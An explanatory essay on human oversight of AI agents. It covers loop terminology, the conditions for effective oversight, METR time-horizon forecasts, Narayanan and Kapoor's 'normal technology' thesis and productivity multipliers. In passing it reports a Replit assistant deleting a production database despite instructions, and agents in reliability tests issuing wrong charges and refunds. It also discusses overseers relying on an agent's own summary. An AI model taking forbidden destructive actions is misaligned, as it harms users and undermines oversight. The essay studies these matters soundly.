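# Whether humans must stay in charge of AI systems, and what human oversight can guarantee

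## What it means for a person to direct or check an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch or review what an AI system does, with the power to change or stop it. Companies and public bodies rely on it as a safeguard in medicine, hiring, transport and software, and some laws require it. It is now disputed because AI systems do long stretches of work alone. An agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal between human instructions, can write and test a program for hours before anyone looks at it. People disagree about whether such systems will keep needing human direction, whether humans should stay in charge even if that direction becomes unnecessary, and how much safety a human check adds.

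For example, a programmer has to move a utility company's billing software to a new database, which would take a skilled person about a day. In the morning she writes down what the new version must do, which tests it has to pass and which files an AI agent may touch. The agent then works alone. It stops twice because the company's settings require human approval for any command that deletes records, and she approves both times. A log of the agent's actions scrolls past in another window, next to a stop button. At five o'clock she reads the agent's summary, glances at the test results and releases the new version.

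In the morning she directed the system by deciding what it should do and what counted as done. Everything after that was oversight, or a chance for it. Real projects divide the work similarly. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes scientific software projects in which people defined the goals, success criteria and validation methods, and agents wrote the code. One project involved hifiasm, a program that assembles a complete genome from many short fragments. Before involving the model, the researcher prepared a way to test any change, with one dataset for training and another for validation, which made the result easy to check. The researcher then asked GPT-5.5 to speed the program up, and its changes shortened the running time on real human genomes by nearly 15 percent.

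Direction and oversight can also fall to different people, or to nobody. A manager may give an agent a task and never look at the result, while a security reviewer may study the logs of a task she had no part in setting.

The two approvals in the billing job put the programmer "in the loop", meaning that nothing happens until a person contributes or approves. The log and the stop button put her "on the loop", meaning that the agent carries on by default but she can intervene. Her morning limits on which files the agent may touch are an example of what practitioners sometimes call being "over the loop", where a person sets the bounds in advance and leaves the individual steps alone, though this term has no settled definition.

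### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the spatial language obscures more than it clarifies, and they replace it with a causal test. They consider whether the process could still produce an output that takes effect without the person. If it could not, the person is in the loop and has a constitutive role, which they compare to a gate. If the process produces its output by default, but the person could have prevented, modified or overridden it, she is on the loop and has a corrective role, which they compare to a switch.

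They regard this as a difference in kind that older classifications miss. On an influential scale of automation levels, a computer that acts if the human approves ranks just one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. If a programmer goes to lunch, the work stalls under the approval rule, but the deletion goes ahead without her under the veto rule.

Whether a person is in, on or over the loop also depends on which of the system's processes is meant. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. For emergency braking, she can only adjust the sensitivity beforehand. They call this anticipatory involvement, and it comes closest to being over the loop.

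The timing of the programmer's evening reading also matters. If the release waits for her, she can block it. If the agent had released the software at noon, her reading could only have improved the next version, an arrangement Baum and Laux call asynchronous. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real case of asynchronous oversight for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each commented on at least five conversations a week. Their comments could not change answers students had already read, and the course team used them to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

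Requiring a person to approve each deletion in the billing job may not make it any safer. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared, and who is in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI system creates. An approval gate can operate without such a person. If a programmer clicks "approve" because the last forty requests were harmless, no deletion can happen without that click, but a bad one will still get through. Faas and colleagues write that a gate that people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". Conversely, someone who watches closely all day and never touches the stop button can be providing oversight without changing any output, because they would have stopped a faulty one. A company that counts approvals or interventions therefore learns little about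 the quality of its oversight.

This is partly a matter of definition. Baum and Laux treat oversight as inherently corrective, so an approver who reads every command carefully is both operator and overseer. They see a tension between these roles, because a person who must act for the work to proceed is part of that work. That reduces her critical distance and exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. They suggest an independent reviewer at a higher level, or an interface that flags when her judgment differs from an outside benchmark, but concede that neither removes the problem. The same worry applies to the five o'clock summary. A check needs some basis outside the system being checked, but the agent wrote the summary, so the programmer is judging the work partly by the agent's own account.

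In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor for most deployed decision systems. They point out that a remotely operated robot has an actual loop, because information travels from the sensors to a person and instructions travel back to the machine. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only informing them, without expecting them to act. Sellers of decision systems can blur the two meanings and let customers believe that a person controls the system when that person is only notified. This is a fair complaint about the phrase as a slogan, but it has less force against Baum and Laux, who keep the phrase and tie it to a test that a product can fail.

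### What makes a check effective

Human oversight requires more than a causal position. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because the activity must be deliberate, noticing a mistake by chance does not count as oversight. Somebody has to assign the role and train a person for it.

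The framework sets three conditions for monitoring and two for intervention. The examples below imagine the billing job going wrong at each point.

| Condition in Gaube and colleagues | What it asks | How the billing job could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Do the overseers have the right information? | The log lists each command but omits how many records it deletes. |
| Information detection | Can they notice the signs that matter? | The one dangerous command sits among nine hundred harmless lines. |
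| Information interpretation | Do they read the signs correctly? | The programmer sees the record count fall and assumes the agent removed duplicates. |
| Oversight capability | Do they have the authority, skill and willingness to act? | She spots the fault, but only a manager may halt the job. |
| Intervention feasibility | Is there a workable intervention at that moment? | Stopping halfway would split customers' accounts between two databases. |

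Failure of any one of the five conditions can be enough to let the harm through. If, for illustration, each condition held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59 percent of the time. A check can therefore miss a good deal even when each part of it looks sound.

The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, sorts the requirements a little differently. Overseers need access to the relevant facts, causal power over the system, self-control and fitting intentions. A well-designed log cannot supply the last two. A programmer who fully understands the risk may still approve a release in order to go home on time. In one of the seminar's talks, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that an effective overseer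 is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. An organisation that puts someone in the role without information or power therefore gains no safety and leaves that person to take the blame for failures.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "effective", some more demanding than others. In a handover, the programmer takes over when the agent gets stuck. In error detection, she finds the wrong deletion and overrides it. Synergy is the most demanding, because she has to correct the agent where it is wrong and leave it alone where it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either alone. Evidence that people can manage a handover doesn't show that they can achieve synergy.

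### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about the human role in AI systems often mix three claims, any one of which can be true while the other two are false. The first is that humans are necessary, because the work would fail or be worse without them. The second is that human control is desirable, whether or not it improves the work. The third is that human oversight works, meaning that people reduce harm by checking AI systems.

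Some learning systems repeatedly select the examples they are least certain about for a human annotator to label. The system cannot improve without these labels, but this does not mean that annotators should control the finished system. Their labelling also does not catch the errors the system later makes.

Suppose a program predicted reoffending better than any judge, and judges could not tell its good predictions from its bad ones. Having a judge review the predictions would not make them more accurate. Many people would still want a judge to decide on parole, because they think a court owes the prisoner a decision from someone who can answer for it.

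In a warehouse, robots pick goods all day while an operator watches a dashboard and halts any robot that heads for a blocked aisle. Her oversight works, but the robots pick goods well without her, and if a sensor could halt them equally well, few people would think anything was lost if it replaced her.

The three claims partly depend on one another. Anyone who wants human control purely for safety has to show that the checking works, and those who want it for accountability still need the person in charge to have enough knowledge and power to be held responsible fairly. But a statement that supports one claim is often taken to support all three. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses agents in its own research, says that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems. This describes who is in charge at OpenAI,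 but it does not establish whether the research would suffer without those people or whether they would notice a flawed result.

### What agents can do unaided, and for how long that will hold

The necessity claim depends more directly than the other two on what agents can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of this, the 50 percent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task, based on how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports a stricter version, at 80 percent success.

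By METR's count, the programmer's day-long job is now well within the range of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts their time horizon at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Agents do worse where the work calls for judgment. METR staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday work is also harder for agents than benchmarks are. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75 percent of complex coding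 tasks in inference, the running of trained models. On tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over six months needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

The main dispute about this measure concerns the gap between those two sets of figures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates METR-style horizons from a general index of model capability and calculates that they are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal record at 80 percent success, and 41 times longer than Google's. Other critics accept the trend but question the horizon lengths. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation,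 but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples are not equally difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Even large errors of this sort make little difference to the timing if horizons keep growing at the current pace. Kinniment and colleagues find that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about seven working weeks by late 2027 and more than a working year by late 2028. An error of a factor of 2.3 would shift those dates by a little over four months, and Naam's factor of 33 would shift them by about eighteen. Naam's deeper objection is that horizons on real work are growing far more slowly than the benchmark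 trend. If so, the gap between benchmarks and real work will widen and the extrapolation will fail.

Specialists have trouble forecasting AI capabilities even one year ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. Seven weeks later a new model had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure was close to the original forecast, but it was measured on a harder set of tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable.

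For statements about what agents can do, "the foreseeable future" can reasonably mean about a year, or two at most. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, falls within that span. Anyone who says that people will remain necessary has to say for which tasks and until when. The view that people ought to be in charge needs no such time limit, because it doesn't depend on machines being unable to do the work.

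## The case that people will remain necessary

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the most developed case that AI systems will continue to need people. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, compares AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades while people kept control of it. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which appeared in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He offers it as a guide to the next decade or two, much longer than the year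 or two for which anyone can sensibly forecast what agents will be able to do.

### From rowing to steering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide knowledge work into three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning it. Executing means designing and building it. Delivering means testing, integrating and maintaining it, and being accountable for the result. Teams move back and forth between the layers, and all three require someone to understand the code, the business and the setting. In the billing job, the programmer was deciding when she wrote the morning's instructions, the agent spent the day mostly executing, and her five o'clock check was part of delivering.

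AI shortens execution, the middle layer of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. With AI agents, the developers produced eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. Narayanan estimates that execution was perhaps a third of the work before AI. Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, if a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. When *p* is one third, even instantaneous coding makes the whole job only 1.5 times faster. The GitHub figures imply a *p* of about a quarter, which is close to Narayanan's estimate, though lines of code are a crude measure of speed.

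Execution is automated first because much of it consists of verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked easily and objectively. Developers can train a model against such checks. In the 2025 essay's example from law, sorting legal requests by subject has clear right answers, but drafting a filing does not, and good lawyers may disagree about the strategy. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most are also the hardest to evaluate. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

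As AI takes over the checkable work, people spend more of their time choosing goals and evaluating results. Narayanan compares this to what happened when ships got engines. Crews no longer rowed, but modern ships have dozens of specialised roles concerned with where the ship should go and how to get there. He also likens the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. People can keep this control without approving every action. The 2025 essay treats approving every action as an extreme, because the approver stops checking properly or a less careful competitor wins. It prefers audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

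### How reliable agents are

People have to stay involved in delivery partly because agents that can do a task often fail to do it dependably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for measuring reliability separately from capability, based on four dimensions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks that other researchers had verified.

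| Dimension | Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Run each task five times | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Inject tool faults, change data formats, reword instructions | Most models handled faults and new formats well, but many stumbled on rewording |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Ask for its confidence after each task | Confidence matches average success better than before, but on GAIA it separates successes from failures no better |
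| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have a language model look for violations and grade them | Far fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

The consistency metric measures how predictably an agent succeeds or fails at each task, which an ordinary accuracy score does not. For each task, the team takes the success rate *p* over repeated runs, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the results over all tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and always fails on the others, while another has a 70 percent chance of success on every task. Both are 70 percent accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second, over many runs, scores 0.16. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes. The second would get the same task right five times in a row only about 17 percent of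 the time.

Overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over 24 months in which accuracy rose sharply, according to Narayanan's keynote. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA.

This headline figure probably understates the progress. The overall score leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare disasters, but safety is one of the two areas where recent models improved most. Most models were already close to the maximum score at handling faults and changed formats, so those scores had little room to rise. The consistency score also falls when an agent reaches the right answer by a different route, which matters to an auditor but often not to a customer. The low consistency of outcomes is harder to discount. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which suggests that greater capability alone may not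 solve the problem.

Narayanan argues from these results that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without a person. The agent in the billing job was general-purpose and handled important records, so the programmer had to approve deletions. A reactor's control system can run automatically despite the high stakes because engineers designed it for a narrow job. A general-purpose agent can sort someone's holiday photographs unattended because a mistake would do little harm.

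The rule describes what organisations can do responsibly, and some have already broken it. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Narayanan and Kapoor think such cases make the news because they are unusual. But they also call the lack of data on poorly supervised, high-stakes use one of the most critical gaps in knowledge about AI, so they cannot be sure that such cases are rare. The rule also relies on the person who stays involved to catch the agent's mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues call human review a backstop for unreliable agents, but their experiments did not test how well it works.

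### Whether deciding is hard to automate or only hard to score

Even a perfectly reliable agent would need someone to tell it what to do if decision-making resists automation. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to think it does, some stronger than others.

A good specification depends on what users need, where the market is heading and what the organisation cares about, and much of that is not written down. This is a serious obstacle today, but the problem is access to information. A company could let an agent read its support tickets, transcribe its meetings and interview its customers. Narayanan himself lists unwritten professional knowledge among the barriers he expects to disappear over a couple of decades.

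Judgment and creativity also lack an easy test, so developers have no score to train against and progress is hard to see. Machines might still learn judgment without an answer key, as people do. Experts can also grade open-ended work, though this takes more effort. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers who had spent months on a question reviewed two papers that agents had written about it and rejected both. This is evidence of what current agents lack, and the same kind of expert grading could also be used to track their improvement.

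Narayanan and Kapoor's most interesting reason is economic. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it, so making that decision well no longer gives anyone an advantage. The value of human judgment then "migrates upward" to harder decisions. They see no limit to this process because software keeps growing more complex. This explains why programmers had more to decide after they stopped writing machine code. But a limitless supply of harder decisions does not ensure that people will be better than AI at any of them. If AI systems improve faster than software grows in complexity, there could eventually be no decisions left that people make better than AI.

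Delivery raises a similar problem. Parts of it are routine enough to test, and AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes an attempt to do so. The team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store, which involves steps that coding benchmarks omit, such as signing the app. Accountability is different because a customer may want a human to answer for a product even if an agent made it well. But that customer is asking for human control, which the work itself may not require.

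*AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives a separate reason that does not depend on how good AI becomes. Optimisation needs a measure of success, but public agencies pursue goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era American jobs agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Officials at every level of an organisation face similar trade-offs when they apply a policy to individual cases. Anyone can ask a language model to balance the goals, but Farrell and Shalizi see no general way to measure whether it has balanced them well.

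This is the best reason to think that some decisions cannot be automated, even in principle. However, it is a stronger argument for keeping people in charge than for thinking they are necessary. If nothing can measure the right balance, nobody can show that an official strikes it better than a machine. But the official can have the authority to choose, and voters or courts can hold her accountable for her choice.

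Farrell and Shalizi also argue that people are better able to handle unusual cases. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which makes them less accurate in rare cases, and a model may give no sign that a case is rare. A human official can use an odd case to rethink what the policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it already has. On GAIA, agents' confidence separates successes from failures little better than it used to, which fits this worry. If the weakness persists, organisations will need people for the exceptions, though nobody has shown that it must persist.

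### What employment figures can prove

Narayanan also appeals to experience. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. Instead, radiologists adopted AI enthusiastically and their number grew. Machine translation has been close to human quality for nearly a decade, yet according to the keynote, the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Narayanan attributes both outcomes largely to demand, since people buy more of a service when it becomes faster and cheaper.

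That explanation weakens the figures as evidence that people are needed. Employment in an occupation is roughly the amount of work customers want multiplied by the human time each piece takes. Suppose AI cuts a translator's time per page to a quarter, and customers order four times as many pages. The number of translators stays the same, although a person now does much less of each translation. If the time per page later falls to zero, translators will have no work however many pages customers order. Stable employment shows that some human time remains and that demand has kept up, but not why that time remains. The machine may still make errors that only a translator notices, but customers may also just prefer a person, or the law may require one.

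The translation figures are in doubt. The 2025 essay named translators among the few occupations that had already seen "substantial job losses", which is hard to reconcile with the keynote.

Software engineering is a better test, because few rules require a human programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York State added a checkbox for AI to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025. By late May 2026 only one company had ticked it, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may underreport, but these figures are strong evidence that agents had not already replaced programmers on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about the future, because at the doubling rate METR measured,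 the length of task that agents can handle would have roughly tripled since May.

### The race between assisted people and AI alone

The argument extends even to AI systems that surpass unaided people at most tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor think human ability depends mainly on knowledge and tools and is seldom limited by biology. Someone from the ancient past would consider a modern person with a computer superintelligent. AI is another such tool, so improving it also increases what people can do with it. In his keynote, Narayanan describes a race between people using AI and AI systems acting alone. He believes people can win, but doesn't think they will do so automatically. He spends about ten hours a week learning new methods and subjects, and tries to master a task himself before using AI for it.

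*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that the comparison guarantees a win for the human side, because that side includes the AI and so benefits from anything the AI gains. This objection is largely right. A person can always hand the task to the AI and accept the result, which is no worse than the AI working alone, apart from the delay. But the pair may also do no better than the AI alone, in which case the person contributes nothing. For people to be necessary, the pair has to achieve what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, also known as complementarity.

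In chess, teams of a human and a computer lost their advantage over computers alone. Garry Kasparov promoted these "centaur" teams after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and he argued until at least 2017 that they beat the strongest computers. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human can hardly improve on a chess program, but they attribute this to the program's speed and expect few real tasks to depend so heavily on fast calculation.

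The reply offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample. The problem did not call for quick reactions, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent accuracy after progress had stalled at about 40 percent. The reply also cites new proofs found by AI systems. One could answer that AlphaFold succeeded through massive computation, as chess programs did, and that biologists now use it as a tool. But if "speed" covers any problem that enough computation can solve, there may be many more tasks like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

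Their 2025 essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions could help settle the question, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that both are on the way to being falsified. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and might match expert "superforecasters" by mid-2027. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in debates.

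Neither result refutes the predictions yet, because the median member of the public is not a trained forecaster, matching experts falls short of outperforming them, and changing one's mind in a debate requires no sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor's defence, in a 2025 guide to their thesis in AI as Normal Technology, is that human forecasting can improve with better data and AI-assisted research. That is reasonable, but it makes the prediction about forecasting harder to refute. A fair test would compare a forecasting team that uses an AI system with the same system working alone, and measure whether the team adds anything.

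### If AI automates AI research

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander argues that claims about what AI cannot do will soon be out of date, because he expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. He calls this the main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. He also thinks they focus on the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals buying prediction software, when the most aggressive users set the pace. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so the obstacles that slow a hospital hardly apply to them.

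Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main limits lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. A new medicine, for example, may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of people. Narayanan separates four things that people often treat as one: self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none implies any other. A system that automatically tried thousands of small changes to its successor and kept the best would improve itself in a sense, but he would call that an elaborate search through settings.

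Outside limits are a good reason to expect slow effects, but a slow process does not necessarily need human direction. A drug trial needs patients and years of observation whether a scientist or an AI designs it. These limits support the case for human necessity only where human judgment is in short supply.

Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-workers come closer to that point when they apply Amdahl's law to AI research. If AI made 80 percent of the work a hundred times faster and people did the rest at their usual pace, research overall would go about 4.8 times faster. With 99 percent automated, it would go about 50 times faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of the work is left to people. The formula treats that share as fixed, but in Alexander's scenario AI takes over more and more of it. The two rejected papers suggest that people's share still includes research judgment.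 The team calls this result tentative because it rests on two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they had said little about self-improvement because they did not expect it to lead to superintelligence. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had made measuring progress towards self-improvement one of four research directions for a new nonprofit, partly to get early warning if they are wrong.

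Narayanan and Kapoor also have a reply that would hold even if they were wrong about what AI can do. They describe their thesis as "as much a prescription as a prediction". If agents could one day make decisions and deliver results as well as people, Narayanan and Kapoor would still use liability law, regulation and professional norms to keep humans accountable. Narayanan says that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if those systems behaved as intended. In that case he would be arguing that people should stay in charge whether or not the work still needed them.

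## The case that a few people will gain large multipliers

Human work could remain necessary but be done by only a few people. Some forecasters expect AI to raise the output of the best-placed people enormously and to do little for everyone else. A person's capability multiplier is the ratio of what they achieve with AI to what they achieve without it. In this scenario, the people at the top keep their jobs, each produce ten or a hundred times as much as before, and take over work that others used to do.

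Miessler (2026), a security specialist who once worked at Apple, states the case most directly in *AI Layoffs Aren't About AI*. Miessler argues that AI cannot yet come close to replacing the best tenth of a large company's staff, but that these people can use it to do their weaker colleagues' work. Companies would therefore rather dismiss everyone else and let the best become "10 or 100x what they were by wielding AI". Miessler advises readers to join the top tenth or work for themselves. The essay contains no measurements, and it gives the share of staff that companies no longer want as 75 percent in one place and 90 percent in another.

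Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a milder version of this case. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Anthropic's Claude models now do much of that work. Anthropic therefore hires more people with long experience, because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", Clark said in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. AEI, an American think tank, says a small elite could command large numbers of AI agents while everyone else competes against them. It also says the opposite could happen, with agents giving expert help to people who could never afford it.

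Miessler does not expect even the top tenth to be safe forever. Lichtenberg (2026) quotes his view that the ideal number of employees in any company is zero, and Fortune (2026) raises the possibility that the best performers are only delaying their replacement by a few years. Some arithmetic helps explain why very large multipliers might not last.

### How large a multiplier can be

Amdahl's law also limits one person's multiplier. If a share *h* of a job still needs the person and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the multiplier is

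1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the multiplier approaches 1/*h*. A person who still has to do a tenth of the work cannot gain more than tenfold, however fast the AI is. The table shows what happens when AI works 100 times faster than the person did.

| Share that still needs the person (*h*) | Human time left in a 40-hour job | Multiplier when *s* = 100 | Limit with instantaneous AI |
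|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 12 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 percent | 4 hours | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 24 minutes | 50 | 100 |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described something like the middle row. According to Fortune (2026), he said that when people do only 10 percent of a job, that part "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. He was talking about everyone, so a tenfold multiplier need not be limited to an elite.

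For a hundredfold multiplier, *h* has to be below 1 percent. The person spends less than 24 minutes on what used to be a week's work, then moves on to the next of a hundred such jobs. At this level, multiplying people differs little from replacing them. An AI system that makes a lawyer a hundred times as productive does more than 99 percent of what the lawyer used to do. The lawyer may still direct all of it, but will be well paid only if few other people could do those 24 minutes of work. Miessler's scenario therefore depends on the remaining human work being something that only the best can do.

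The person also becomes what slows the work down most. When *h* is 10 percent, the human part of the old 40-hour job takes four hours and the AI part about 22 minutes. Automating those four hours as well would raise the multiplier from 9 to 100. Employers therefore have a strong reason to look for ways to replace people who have large multipliers.

The formula leaves out several things that raise or lower the multiplier. It describes one job from start to finish, but a person can direct many agents at once. While one agent works, she can instruct another, so she no longer has to wait for the AI. In the bottom row this would double her multiplier from 50 to 100, but no higher, because her own hours would run out.

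New work does not fit the formula either, because there is no record of how long it took before. In a survey of Anthropic's own engineers and researchers, respondents reported that 27 percent of their work with Claude was tasks nobody would otherwise have done. Some of this may be valuable work that was previously out of reach, and some may not have been worth the effort.

Handing work over also creates work, because someone has to write the instructions and check the results, and both count towards *h*. If checking takes 2 percent of the time the job once took, the multiplier cannot exceed 50. Finally, a hundred times the output is seldom worth a hundred times as much. Among the GitHub developers whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, releases grew far less than lines of code.

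### Who gains more, the novice or the expert

Whether AI widens the gap between workers depends on which part of the job they differ in. Suppose a senior lawyer takes five hours over a contract, one to decide on the terms and four to write it. A junior lawyer takes two hours to decide and five to write. If AI does all the writing, the senior's time falls from five hours to one and the junior's from seven to two. The senior has a multiplier of 5 and the junior 3.5, so the gap widens. But if the junior decides as quickly as the senior and needs nine hours to write, AI cuts the junior's time from ten hours to one. The junior then has a multiplier of 10 and catches up with the senior.

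The first large studies found that novices gained most. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and co-authors studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who received an AI assistant. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) reports that productivity rose by 15 percent overall and by about 30 percent among the less experienced and less skilled. Workers with two months' experience matched colleagues with six. The assistant had learned from millions of conversations, including the best workers' replies, so it supplied what the novices lacked. Interest.co.nz describes another early experiment in which below-average performers improved by 43 percent and top performers by 17 percent.

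Even these early results included an exception. The IMF's *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) reports that in a university debating competition, generative AI made stronger debaters 12 percent more likely to win and changed little for weaker ones. Debaters have to choose among the AI's arguments and defend them against an opponent, and good debaters are already better at both.

Those tools mostly suggested words for a person to use, whereas agents take over much longer stretches of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model, not a researcher, read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. It considered how precisely the user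 gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. An accountant who has never written Python could rate as an expert by telling Claude exactly which bookkeeping rules a program had to enforce.

The model also judged whether each session achieved what the user wanted. A session counted as a verified success only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic then compared sessions from the same month that had the same kind of work, subject and broad type of user, and similar estimated value. Novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at the intermediate level or above. Novices reached at least partial success in 77 percent of sessions, compared with 91 to 92 percent for the more skilled users. Most of the gain came by the intermediate level, so a working knowledge of the subject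 was nearly as useful as mastery.

Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time and people in other jobs 29 percent. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. This division resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's split between deciding and executing.

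Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice. After Anthropic adjusted for the different tasks experts bring, each step up the expertise scale added 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more text. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40 percent more actions and 60 percent more text, far less than a tenfold gain.

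Even these figures may overstate the value of expertise. Users who ask Claude to verify its work can be rated as more expert, and verification also produces the passing tests that make a success count as verified. Part of the link between expertise and success therefore comes from how Anthropic defined them.

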